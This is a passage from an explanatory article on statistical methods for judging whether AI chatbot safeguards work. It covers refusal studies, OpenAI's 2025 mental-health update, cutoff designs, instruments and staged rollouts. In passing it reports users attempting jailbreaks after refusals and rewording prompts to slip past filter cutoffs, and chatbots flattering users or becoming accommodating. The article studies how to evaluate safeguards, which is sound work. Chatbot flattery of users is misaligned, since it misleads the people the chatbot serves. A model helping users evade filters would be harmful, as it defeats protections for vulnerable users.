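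Most of the analysis relies on similar prompts, not identical ones. Kireyev acknowledges that the model may respond to style or to signs of a jailbreak (an attempt to get around its safety training) that the embedding misses. The propensity model may also fit poorly. The model refused the hypnosis story prompt in nine of ten conversations, but the propensity model estimated a 56% chance of refusal for one of those nine and 50% for the conversation in which the model answered. One hand-picked prompt is weak evidence, but it fits the concern of Schulte and colleagues, because Kireyev used decision trees to fit the models.

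The labels are another source of error. The study's two automated graders agreed on 89% of first replies. Relabeling everything with the second grader reduced the estimated loss for Vicuna-13b from 7.1 to 1.8 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The losses for the GPT-4 versions also shrank but remained clearly different from zero.

The outcome measures a downside of refusing, not the harm that refusing prevents. If somebody gives up on building a weapon after a refusal, the study counts the lost message as a downside. It also counts users as lost if they open a new conversation and paste in the same request, which some of them did. Writing again doesn't mean that a user is satisfied either, because 20% of the non-empty messages after a refusal used jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.5% after an answer. To estimate harm prevented, a company could keep the design but measure whether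 users eventually got the dangerous content, including in later conversations. The effect sizes may not apply to current products, because the newest of the 15 models dates from April 2025 and many users of these research sites were enthusiasts or testers.

### When a model nearly always refuses

Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, so 757 of the 2,365 conversations contained an answer. The estimated chance of refusal was above 90% for nearly half the prompts. The doubly robust estimate was a loss of 24.5 points (confidence interval 12.9 to 36.1), although the raw gap was about 16 points. Kireyev attributes the large estimate to extrapolation, since the outcome model had to predict how users would react to answers that Llama almost never gave. The study therefore left Llama out of the 13 models.

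Analysts often respond to poor overlap by trimming, or dropping cases with extreme propensity scores. Keeping only prompts with an estimated refusal chance between 10% and 90% reduced Llama's estimated loss to 18.0 points. Trimming also changes the estimand, because the result applies only to prompts that the model sometimes answered. This is a serious limitation for safety work. A good safeguard almost always refuses the requests that companies probably care most about, such as those for weapon instructions, so trimming drops them.

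Adding features can make overlap worse. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) explains that recording more about each case makes hidden confounding less plausible but also makes the intervention easier to predict. Suppose half of all conversations get an intervention, every propensity is between 10% and 90%, and the features are uncorrelated within each group. With ten features, the paper's formula limits the difference between the two groups' means to 1.7 standard deviations, averaged over the features. With 1,024 features, the limit is 0.17. If the groups differ by more than this, some propensities must be outside the 10% to 90% range.

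### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Since no test can rule out hidden confounding, analysts ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Rosenbaum's method applies to matched pairs in which one case got the intervention and the other didn't. Without hidden confounding, each case in a pair was equally likely to get it. The analyst supposes that a hidden confounder could change those odds by a factor of up to Γ, so each case's probability of getting the intervention could be anywhere from 1/(1 + Γ) to Γ/(1 + Γ). If Γ is 3, the range is 25% to 75%. The analyst then finds the smallest Γ at which the result could lose statistical significance.

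For example, suppose that exactly one of the two users wrote again in each of 100 matched pairs, and that in 70 of those pairs it was the user whose request the model had answered. If refusals had no effect and there were no hidden confounding, a count of 70 or more would occur less than 0.01% of the time. With Γ = 1.6, it could occur about 5% of the time, so a hidden confounder of that strength could account for the result.

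In Kireyev's study, Γ exceeds 3 for six of the 13 combinations, which is conventionally considered strong evidence. The highest value is 6.34, for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the next is 4.94, for GPT-4o mini on general traffic. But the 4.94 comes from matching on the risk score alone, which gave a loss of 13.1 points. Matching on the prompt text as well reduced the loss to 1.0 point, which is not distinguishable from zero. Koala's value of 3.13 has the same problem. In both cases, the omitted text seems to have been about as strong a confounder as the Γ value implied was needed to overturn the result.

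Γ also depends on the amount of data. If 10,000 pairs split 70 to 30 in the same way, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.25, even though the pattern of behavior is the same. The test also treats matched pairs as independent. For the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, both members of most pairs came from the same internet address and many users appeared repeatedly, so its Γ of 3.31 is probably too high.

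The E-value applies the same idea to a risk ratio, RR, which is the harm rate with the intervention divided by the rate without it:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the risk ratio is below one, the analyst inverts it first, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains. If a filter appears to halve the harm rate, the risk ratio is 0.5, its inverse is 2, and the E-value is 2 + √2 = 3.41. After adjustment for the recorded features, a hidden confounder could explain away the whole effect if it were 3.41 times as common in one group as in the other and also made harm 3.41 times as likely. If one of these ratios were only 2.5, the other would have to be 6.

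*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends also reporting the E-value for the confidence interval. If the interval for the halving ran from 0.28 to 0.90, the E-value for the end nearer to no effect would be only 1.46. The paper also recommends naming plausible hidden confounders and comparing the E-value with the associations of measured features.

By this comparison, an E-value of 3.41 can be small for chatbot logs. In the routing table, risky conversations were eight times as common in the safer model's traffic as in the default model's, and they were 50 to 60 times as likely to be harmful as ordinary conversations. An unrecorded trait with associations half as strong could easily explain away an apparent halving of harm. By contrast, *A First Course in Causal Inference* calculates an E-value of about 21 for smoking and lung cancer, from a 1958 study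 in which smokers were nearly 11 times as likely to develop the disease.

### Why agreement between methods can mislead

Researchers often apply several adjustment methods and treat similar answers as support for a causal conclusion. In the routing table, outcome regression, weighting and doubly robust estimation all give exactly 1.38% and 2.31%. With risk group as the only recorded feature and no further modeling assumptions, the three methods are algebraically equivalent, so they have to agree. If the router had also used some unrecorded sign of danger, they would still agree, and all three would be wrong by the same amount.

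Agreement between methods is evidence against errors they don't share. Outcome regression can fail if the model of harm is bad, and weighting can fail if the model of who gets the intervention is bad, so similar results from the two suggest that neither model is badly wrong. But all the methods assume there is no unmeasured confounding, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption. Kireyev makes this point about the study's own four estimators. The doubly robust estimates typically differed by only about one point from those based on trimming or on matching with embeddings, but they all depend on the same embedding and risk score.

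## What does a before-and-after comparison show?

A before-and-after comparison shows how much harm rose or fell around the time of an intervention. To attribute that change to the intervention, an analyst must estimate what would have happened without it, using either the earlier trend or a group that didn't get the intervention. Stable differences between people matter less than when comparing different users, because both measurements come from the same service or the same users. But anything else that changed at about the same time can bias the result.

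### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI launched its update for people in distress on October 3, 2025, and later that month published three kinds of evidence that it had worked. The table shows how much undesired replies fell according to each. OpenAI reported the test results as shares of acceptable replies, so a rise from 77% to 91% appears in the table as a 61% fall in undesired replies (from 23% to 9%).

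| Evidence | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from real traffic | GPT-5 of August 15 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated scores on hard test sets | Previous GPT-5 | 89% | 61% | 94% |

Both models answered the same test conversations, so changes in users or elsewhere in the product can't explain the difference in scores. This makes the scores good evidence that the new model itself gives fewer bad replies to hard prompts, but they don't reliably show how much bad replies fell in ordinary use. The size of the fall varies even among sets of hard prompts, and was 44% and 47% on two other self-harm sets in OpenAI's addendum.

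The addendum also covers topics the update didn't target. Failures on harassment prompts fell by only 15%, and failures on extremism prompts rose slightly. The improvement was therefore concentrated on the topics OpenAI had targeted, which makes a general change in behavior or grading a less likely explanation.

The clinicians' ratings add human judgment, but their baseline is an older model, GPT-4o. If the August version was no worse than GPT-4o, the percentage fall from GPT-4o on the same conversations should be at least as large as the fall from the August version. The clinicians' percentages are smaller, so either the August version was worse than GPT-4o, or the clinicians saw different conversations or judged them differently.

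Only the first row concerns real traffic. It supports the claim that bad replies became less common among the conversations OpenAI's system counted, but not that the new model caused the whole drop. OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations may have changed which conversations each model handled, and its break reminders could have prevented some failures by shortening long conversations. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines. The users may have changed too, since students in many countries return to school between August and October. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% drop to "additional safeguards and the improved model."

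Suppose bad replies occurred in 10% of these conversations in August and 3.5% in October, a 65% fall. If the other changes alone would have reduced the rate to 7%, the new model's own effect was a 50% reduction, from 7% to 3.5%. The test results make it hard to believe that the update did nothing, but we can't tell from the published figures how much of the 65% fall it caused.

### Interrupted time series

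With weekly measurements, an analyst can project the earlier trend past the launch and compare the projection with what happened. This design is called an interrupted time series, and its usual model is:

harm rate in week t = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

Here T is the launch week, and D is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards. The starting rate is a, the weekly trend before launch is b, the jump at launch is c, and the change in trend after launch is d.

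Suppose the harm rate starts at 100 per 100,000 conversations and falls by 4 every week for 20 weeks, and a company launches a useless filter halfway through. The rate averages 82 in the first ten weeks and 42 in the last ten, so a simple comparison wrongly attributes a 49% reduction to the filter. The time series model correctly estimates that both c and d are zero. However, it assumes that the old trend would have continued, which can't be true forever because the trend would reach zero in week 25.

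Trends can appear even when nobody changes the model. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analyzed conversations from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. Over that time, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions, and for some kinds of distress it increasingly set boundaries or referred people to outside help instead of pushing back. If a safeguard to encourage referrals had been launched in week three, it would have appeared to cause a change that was already under way. Comparing users at the same stage of use before and after the launch would avoid this error.

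Estimating seasonal patterns requires at least one year of earlier data, and preferably several, but few chatbot versions have that much. Data from adjacent weeks also tend to be similar, so standard errors that treat weeks as independent are usually too small.

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) used an interrupted time series, with standard errors that allow for this resemblance, to study a warning campaign about child sexual abuse material on the dark web. Just after the campaign began, the odds of triggering a warning were 0.92 times what the earlier trend predicted (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.13). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 25% reduction in the odds to a 13% increase, including no change. The interval for the change in slope, 0.99 to 1.00 per day, is narrower but still includes a large effect, because odds that shrink by 1% a day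 fall by about 26% in a month.

Better statistics can't separate the effects of two changes that happen together. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) analyzed posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners before and after OpenAI released GPT-5. Posts had been growing slightly more positive. Their tone shifted only a little right after the release, but then grew steadily more negative. OpenAI had also replaced GPT-4o, which many members loved, with little warning, so the analysis can't distinguish dislike of the new model from grief over the old one. A change in trend is especially hard to attribute because anything that happens in the following weeks can contribute to it.

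Following the same people removes changes in who uses the service, but other changes can still affect the comparison. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that flags problems such as overconfidence and flattery. The extension recorded flags without showing them in the first week and displayed them in the second. Users questioned or checked the reply after 8.7% of hidden flags and 10.8% of visible ones. The difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all participants said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms.

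Recording hidden flags gave the study a baseline from the same detector, which flagged 43% of replies in the first week and 44% in the second. But the study had no control group, and the researchers paid participants up to $40 for rating flags in the second week. That payment alone could have made people read the flagged replies more carefully. Showing the flags to a random half of the participants, and paying everyone to rate replies, would have separated the effect of the flags from the effect of the payment.

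### Safeguards that follow a spike

Companies often act when harm has just reached an unusual high. Part of such a high is usually temporary, so the rate tends to fall afterwards whether or not the company does anything. This is regression to the mean. If the influence of past weeks fades at a constant rate, then:

expected rate k weeks later = long-run average + rᵏ × (spike − long-run average)

where r is the correlation between one week and the next. Suppose the long-run average is 50 harmful conversations per 100,000, a spike reaches 90, and r is 0.5. The expected rate is 70 after one week and 52.5 after four. A useless safeguard launched at the peak would thus appear to cut harm by 42% in a month.

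A long baseline that includes quiet periods reduces the problem. The company can also check what happened after earlier spikes of similar size that prompted no response.

A randomized control group shows how much of an improvement would have happened anyway. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested whether conversations with a chatbot would change the behavior of Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. A sizable minority expressed reflection or a willingness to change during the conversations, but the study found no change in participants' later behavior relative to the control group. Without that group, any natural return to calmer behavior could have been mistaken for an effect of the conversations.

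Hard test sets have a similar weakness when developers build them from conversations in which a model failed. Chatbots answer partly at random, so some of those failures were bad luck, and the same model would do better on a second attempt. OpenAI reran the August model on its new mental health and emotional reliance test sets, which removes this luck if the scores come from fresh replies.

### Ordinary variation within a deployment

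Harm rates can vary considerably while the same model is in use. Williams and colleagues measured how much the weekly rates of various kinds of misbehavior changed within deployments of GPT-5-series Thinking models and between successive models. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the largest changes tended to accompany new models.

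Some of this variation may be the effect of interventions, because OpenAI changed the models' system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments. Chance also matters, especially for rare harms. The study sampled about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's 14-week window, in which bad replies about self-harm occurred at a rate of 5.6 per 100,000. If the sample was spread evenly, that is less than one case a week, so going from one case to two would look like a doubling.

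Rates can also rise and fall between releases. The measured rate of hateful output per 100,000 replies was 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. A filter with no effect, if launched with GPT-5.2, would have appeared to cut the rate by more than half.

The paper lists 27 changes in disallowed content from one model to the next, and the largest decrease is 60%, for extremism. Ordinary variation is therefore unlikely to explain all of OpenAI's 65% reduction in October 2025. The comparison is rough because the October update changed ChatGPT's default model, while the paper covers the Thinking models.

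### Difference-in-differences

If only some users get an intervention, the others can show how the rate would have changed without it. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the group without the intervention from the change in the group with it:

effect = (after − before, with the intervention) − (after − before, without it)

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the intervention, both groups' harm rates would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Analysts can instead assume that both rates would have changed by the same percentage. Whether a safeguard appears to work can depend on which assumption they choose.

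For example, harm per 100,000 conversations falls from 80 to 50 in countries that get a filter and from 20 to 10 in countries that don't:

| Assumption | Expected rate without the filter | Actual rate | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal absolute trends | 80 − 10 = 70 | 50 | 29% reduction |
| Equal proportional trends | 80 × (10 / 20) = 40 | 50 | 25% increase |

More data doesn't resolve the contradiction. If each of the four rates is calculated from 100,000 independent conversations, neither estimate is distinguishable from no effect. With 10 million conversations per rate, the 95% confidence interval is 17.5 to 22.5 fewer harmful conversations per 100,000 under the first assumption, and a 15% to 36% increase under the second. Both estimates are then highly statistically significant, even though at least one is wrong.

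Earlier data can help the analyst choose between the two assumptions. If the rates a month before the first measurement had been 90 and 30, both groups would have been falling by equal amounts. If they had been 160 and 40, both would have been halving. Knowing the cause of the trend also helps. For example, a model update that prevents half of all bad replies everywhere would lower both rates by the same percentage. The best solution is to use a comparison group that starts at about the same rate as the treated group, because both assumptions then give about the same answer.

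The comparison group can also reveal a change unrelated to the intervention. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied an AI writing feature rather than a safety intervention, but the same problem applies. After the platform began testing the feature, the trend in petition outcomes seemed to improve both in the countries that had it and in the control countries. An analyst who looked only at the countries with the feature could have credited it with a wider change.

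Companies often launch a change in one country or product after another, called a staggered rollout. Each place can serve as a comparison until its own launch. Using it as a comparison afterwards can cause errors, because the intervention's effect may still be growing. Suppose a filter cuts harm by 10 points in its first month and by 30 in its second. Without the filter, the rate would stay at 100:

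| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, filter from month 2 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Country B, filter from month 3 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

In month 2, Country A falls by 10 while Country B stays level, which gives the correct effect of −10. In month 3, Country B falls by 10 while Country A falls by 20. Using Country A as the comparison group then gives an effect of +10, so the filter seems to cause harm in Country B. A standard regression on all the data can mix both comparisons. Analysts can avoid this by using only places where the filter hasn't launched yet as the comparison group.

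If a company starts a rollout where harm has recently spiked, regression to the mean will make the first launches look especially successful. Spillover is another risk if abusers move their accounts to a country without the filter.

### Synthetic control

Sometimes no single comparison group has followed the same path as the group that got the intervention. The analyst can then use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several groups, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. The analyst chooses the weights that most closely reproduce the treated group's path before the intervention. For instance, if harm rates were 60 in one country and 100 in another, weights of 75% and 25% would match a country with a rate of 70. The same weights have to keep matching over many weeks before the intervention.

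*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used this method to study two events in spring 2025. On April 28, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later, the large deepfake site MrDeepfakes shut down. The study compared the deepfake sections of three other sites with weighted averages of the same sites' other pornographic sections.

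Posting rose above the synthetic control by an average of 737 posts a week on one site and by 3,294 on 4chan's request board. On the third site, posts with an "AI-generated" tag rose by 103 a week, but posts tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" showed no distinguishable change.

To judge whether such gaps could be chance, the researchers repeated the analysis as if each of the other sections had been the one affected. The p-value is 1/N if the real gap, relative to the control's earlier error, is the largest of N. The paper calls the increase on 4chan significant, but with only ten usable sections there, the p-value could not be lower than 0.10, however large the increase.

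The timing also makes the results hard to interpret. On the first site, posting began to rise above its expected level in mid-March, before the House vote but around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Moving the assumed start to March 16 barely changed the estimated increase (763 posts a week), but we can't tell from this whether users were anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one. 4chan was also offline from April 14 to April 25 after an incident, just before the vote.

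The Act may also have affected the comparison sections, because it covers real images published without consent as well as deepfakes. It could have reduced posting in some of those sections, making the deepfake sections look busier by contrast. Better AI tools could also have increased deepfakes without any change in law. The study is therefore weak evidence that the events increased deepfake posting, but better evidence that they didn't cause a large, lasting drop on these sites.

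Studying many interventions together would help, because each one coincides with different unrelated events. In *The Big Ban Theory*, Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026) say that existing research often covers only one or a few moderation actions. They published a large dataset of activity before and after many such actions.

### Launches that reach everyone at once

When every user gets an update on the same day, there is no group without it to compare against. One option is to follow the same users through several launches. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) did this with the most active 1% of users in WildChat, to test whether updates to GPT models made their conversations less diverse. It adjusted for the user, the date and other features of the conversations. All six estimates pointed to less diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The study measured diversity rather than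 harm. Studying several launches also doesn't remove a confounder that accompanies every launch, such as publicity.

Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes comparing users of the same version who use it for different tasks. If an update improves coding more than fiction, programmers get a better product than novelists do. The method calculates each user's exposure to quality as follows:

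exposure = sum over tasks of (user's earlier share of use for the task × current version's quality score for the task)

It then subtracts the average exposure among everyone using that version, and adjusts for the version, the week and the user's earlier activity. This removes the effect of publicity or a holiday that affects all users equally. The task shares come from the first seven weeks and stay fixed, because users may shift towards tasks that the new version does well.

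Tribbia, who works at Google, tested the method on simulated data covering 100,000 users, 26 weeks and three versions. It recovered 81 to 88% of the known effect of quality on the number of days users were active. Seven weeks of data give only a noisy measure of what people use a chatbot for, which pulls the estimate towards zero. After a correction for this noise, the estimate was 102% of the true effect (confidence interval 92 to 111%). When the task shares were updated every week instead of frozen, the method recovered only 62%.

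The method was less accurate at estimating the effect on whether users left the service. Its estimate was 136% of the true effect, and the correction raised this to 158%, although the wide confidence intervals included the true value. For session length, the estimate was almost exactly right before the correction and too large after it. An analyst with real data wouldn't know the true effect, so they couldn't easily tell when to apply the correction.

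The comparison also depends less on the launch than it first appears to. In the simulation, the coding score rose from 3.50 to 4.41 and the creative writing score from 2.79 to 3.77. Considering only these two tasks, a user who spends 80% of the time coding starts with an exposure 0.43 points higher than one who spends 80% writing, and ends 0.38 points higher, so the gap existed before the launch. The method therefore relies heavily on assuming that programmers and writers with the same recorded characteristics would be equally active if quality were equal. Tribbia acknowledges that hidden traits affecting both task choice and engagement would violate the method's assumptions, and success on simulated data can't show that real users lack such traits.

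This assumption is much harder to defend when the outcome is harm. An analyst could replace quality scores with safety scores for each topic and measure how often users come to harm. But people who discuss suicide are at higher risk than people who discuss spreadsheets, whatever the chatbot does, and their risk changes differently over time. Someone who wrote about suicide during the baseline weeks may have been at the worst point of a crisis, so later improvement could be regression to the mean.

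The rarity of suicidal conversations is a further obstacle. Tribbia fitted the main model to 2,000 users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about three people in a typical group of 2,000 in any week. Even all 100,000 simulated users would include only about 150, and few of them would devote a stable share of their conversations to the topic.

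The method could be more useful for common outcomes that logs record, such as very long sessions or daily use late at night. Before relying on it even for these outcomes, a company could test it on a launch that also had a randomized control group and check whether the two estimates agree. The method probably wouldn't work for severe harms to users. For harmful replies, the company can grade conversations on each topic directly and use difference-in-differences to compare the topics the update targeted with those it didn't.

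## What can cutoffs and partial randomization add?

A filter that blocks every prompt with a risk score above 0.9 violates the overlap condition. But the log still contains unblocked prompts that scored 0.899, and these should be almost the same as blocked prompts that scored 0.901. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. It can remove confounding from variables that nobody recorded, because a tiny difference in score determines which of these prompts the filter blocks.

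### Just above and just below

Let S be the score and t the cutoff. If the filter acts on every case above t and on none below it, the estimand is the effect on cases at the cutoff:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = t] = E[Y | S just above t] − E[Y | S just below t]

This holds if the harm rate would change smoothly with the score, both with the filter and without it.

Few prompts score almost exactly 0.90, so analysts use a wider range and fit a line on each side. Suppose the outcome is whether a user gets harmful content in the following week. Without the filter, the risk would be 10% at a score of 0.90 and would rise by one percentage point for every 0.01 increase in score. The filter lowers the risk by three points. Users who scored between 0.85 and 0.90 have an average risk of 7.5%, and those between 0.90 and 0.95 have 9.5%, so comparing the averages makes the filter look harmful. The fitted lines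 reach 10% and 7% at the cutoff, which gives the correct three-point reduction. A wider range adds data but makes the result depend more on whether the lines have the right shape.

Users can bias the comparison by rewording prompts until they barely pass. The log would then contain too many scores just below the cutoff and too few just above, and the group below would include the most persistent users. Analysts check for this bunching and check that features the filter can't have affected, such as the account's age and earlier violations, don't jump at the cutoff. Neither check can detect whether the company uses the same cutoff for another intervention. If a score above 0.9 also alerts a human reviewer, the estimate combines the effects of both interventions.

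### Deleted comments on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this design to study comments that 1.3 million adult American Facebook users posted between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold. It deleted comments above a higher threshold and warned the author, who also lost posting rights for a day if they had recently broken the rules. The researchers took each user's first comment within 0.05 of a threshold and counted how many of that user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted.

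The score didn't completely determine what happened. A user's report could get a comment deleted below the threshold, and other systems could spare one above it. Statisticians call such a design fuzzy, and the effect is a ratio:

effect of deletion = jump in the outcome at the cutoff / jump in the chance of deletion at the cutoff

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduced later violations by 0.05 per user, deletion would have prevented 0.1 violations per user. This estimate applies to comments that Facebook deleted only because their scores crossed the threshold.

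The table shows the estimated reductions for users with no recent violation, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number is an increase.

| Days after the comment | Fewer comments hidden or deleted | Fewer comments posted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.117 (0.084 to 0.151) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.0) |
| 14 | 0.144 (0.090 to 0.197) | 5.7 (2.2 to 9.3) |
| 21 | 0.196 (0.123 to 0.270) | 4.0 (−1.5 to 9.4) |
| 28 | 0.192 (0.092 to 0.291) | 2.0 (−6.1 to 10.1) |

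Users just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in the first week. Deletion therefore roughly halved violations and cut posting by about a third. The figures are running totals, so more than half of the four-week reduction in violations came in the first week. Users didn't offset this reduction with extra violations later, but the weekly effect seems to have shrunk. The recovery in posting is less certain than the paper suggests, because the interval around the 28-day estimate includes a loss of ten comments.

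The design passed its checks. Scores didn't bunch at the thresholds, and the same outcomes showed no significant jumps there when measured before the comment. In the preceding week, for instance, violations differed by only 0.013 per user.

Hiding a comment changed its author's violations by +0.007 in the first week (−0.011 to 0.026). The sample had more than 700,000 users, so a lack of data can't explain the null result. Grüning and Katsaros, who also found no change in behavior when Nextdoor hid content, think the most straightforward explanation for the difference between deletion and hiding is the warning that comes with deletion. The deletion estimate compares deletion with hiding, because Facebook normally hid comments just below the deletion threshold. Deleting a comment instead of leaving it alone could have a larger effect.

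A more serious concern is that the outcome comes from Facebook's own moderation. Users who learned to word threats so that the classifier missed them would count as having improved. Human labels for a sample of later comments, including ones that Facebook left up, would show how often this happened.

### What happens away from the cutoff

Comparing prompts just above and below a cutoff reveals little about the effect of blocking clear-cut severe cases. Someone whose prompt scores 0.90 may be writing a thriller, while someone whose prompt scores 0.99 may be asking outright how to make a nerve agent. Blocking could stop the first person and only delay the second, or the reverse. Extending the fitted line to 0.99 is guesswork, because the log contains no unblocked prompts there. The estimate is most useful for deciding whether to move the cutoff slightly, since a small move affects only prompts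 near the cutoff, where the estimate applies.

Rephrasing can also make a filter look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 users have a first prompt that scores just below the cutoff, and 100 of them get harmful content. Another 1,000 similar users score just above it, and the filter blocks them all. If we count only replies to the first prompt, the filter appears to prevent all the harm. But if 60 of the blocked users rephrase until they get the content, the filter prevents only 40% of it. Following users from their first attempt gives the right estimate for users near the cutoff. However, users who already know which wordings pass never score above the cutoff, so the comparison can't measure the filter's effect on them. It also misses any deterrent effect of having a filter, because users on both sides of the cutoff face the same one.

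### Server load as an instrument

Sometimes a router's choice of model depends on factors unrelated to the user. *RouteBalance* (2026) describes routers whose choice depends partly on current server load. Like the chance refusals in Kireyev's study, this creates variation that users don't control. A factor that affects who gets the intervention but has no other connection to harm is called an instrumental variable.

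Let Z = 1 when the servers are busy and Z = 0 when they are quiet, and let A = 1 if a safer model answers. The effect is the Wald ratio:

effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0])

Suppose the safer model has spare capacity, so it answers 10% of requests at quiet moments and 30% at busy ones. The harm rate is 1.00% at quiet moments and 0.90% at busy ones. Dividing the change in the harm rate by the change in the safer model's share of requests gives −0.10/0.20, so the safer model lowers the harm rate by 0.5 percentage points for the requests it receives only because the system is busy.

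The exclusion condition requires that load affect harm only through the choice of model. It fails if busy servers also reply slowly and users give up, or if the system shortens its answers when load is high. Load must also be unrelated to who is asking, which isn't true if student use raises load every afternoon. Comparing busy and quiet minutes within the same hour of the week would help. Small violations matter because the ratio magnifies them. If the harm rate at busy moments would have been 0.05 points lower even with no change of model, the estimate is wrong by 0.25 points, which is half its size.

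The estimate applies only to the 20% of requests that go to the safer model when servers are busy and to the default model when they are quiet. It also assumes that busy servers never cause a request to go to the default model instead of the safer one. If the router always sends the riskiest requests to the safer model, the estimate does not cover them. The fuzzy design for Facebook comments works the same way, with crossing the threshold as the instrument.

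Not every company routes requests this way. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The same article describes a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. An accident like this could also serve as an instrument, but this one overlapped with two other bugs that affected Claude's output, so an analyst might blame the routing error for failures that the other bugs caused.

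### Randomizing part of a launch

A company that won't withhold a safeguard from half its users can still randomize when they get it. If a filter is already due to reach 20 countries over ten weeks, the company can draw lots for the order. Every country eventually gets the filter, so the ethical objection is limited to the delay, which a gradual launch would have involved anyway. The delay is harder to justify if the company could have launched everywhere at once, or if a country in crisis is drawn last. Drawing lots also keeps the company from choosing to start where harm has just spiked.

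Once every country has the filter, no comparison group remains, as *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (2025) explains for hospital trials of this kind. Effects that take a year to appear therefore can't be measured unless the launch is equally slow. Spillover is also likely, because abusers can move their accounts to countries without the filter, and users in the first countries can share workarounds before the filter reaches the last countries. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) notes that some analyses discard the first one or two periods after each launch to allow for spillovers. That wouldn't help if the abusers who moved stay in the comparison countries.

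Another option is to randomize only near the cutoff, which *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) calls a tie-breaker design. Everyone above an upper cutoff gets the intervention, nobody below a lower one does, and assignment is random in between. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley recommended such experiments in 1963 and regarded regression discontinuity as a substitute for them. The design measures the effect across the whole middle range, usually more precisely than a cutoff alone does.

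Whether randomizing is ethical depends on where the middle range lies. If a company now blocks prompts above 0.90, randomizing between 0.85 and 0.95 means answering some prompts it now blocks as too dangerous. Randomizing between 0.80 and 0.90 removes no existing protection, though it produces more unnecessary refusals. The company should also assign each user to a group once instead of flipping a coin for every prompt. Otherwise users can resubmit blocked prompts, which gives them a 7 in 8 chance of getting through within three attempts. Someone with several accounts could still have one in each group.

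A company can also run a switchback experiment, in which it alternately turns a safeguard on and off for everyone. This avoids spillover between users who have different versions at the same time, but the effects of one period can carry over into the next. Suppose there would be 10 harmful conversations per 100,000 with a filter and 20 without it, and the old rate persists for half an hour after each switch. If the company switches every hour, the rate averages 15 whether the filter is on or off, so the filter appears to have no effect. The company can recover the true difference by discarding data from the first half hour after each switch.

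*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that if analysts keep the data from just after each switch, the error shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the experiment's length. Halving the error then takes an experiment at least eight times as long, compared with four times for an ordinary experiment. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (Xiong and Chin, 2024) finds that switching less often reduces bias from carryover but makes the estimate noisier. No practical interval would work for emotional dependence that builds up over months. Switching a safeguard off also leaves everybody unprotected at once, and abusers may learn to wait for those hours, so the design suits reminders to take a break better than filters for weapon instructions.

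### The TikTok holdout

Companies often launch a change for almost everyone but keep a small group, called a holdout, on the old version. In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop showing users long runs of harmful content, but withheld the change from about 10% of its American users. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that this group included about 15 million people and that its purpose was to test whether the change reduced time spent on the app. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that a confidential company document shows the group included a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022. TikTok's review found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, 73% of them about sadness or personal struggles.

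TikTok denies that such tests make the platform less safe for the users involved. We can't tell from one death whether the change would have prevented it, but the design is hard to defend. The trials on Nextdoor could reliably detect differences of 0.02 standard deviations in users' activity with 50,000 people in each group, so measuring time spent didn't require 15 million. Even for a harm that affects 1.5 users in 10,000, a test that withheld the safeguard from about 220,000 users and gave it to nine times as many would have an 80% chance of detecting whether the safeguard halved the rate of harm.

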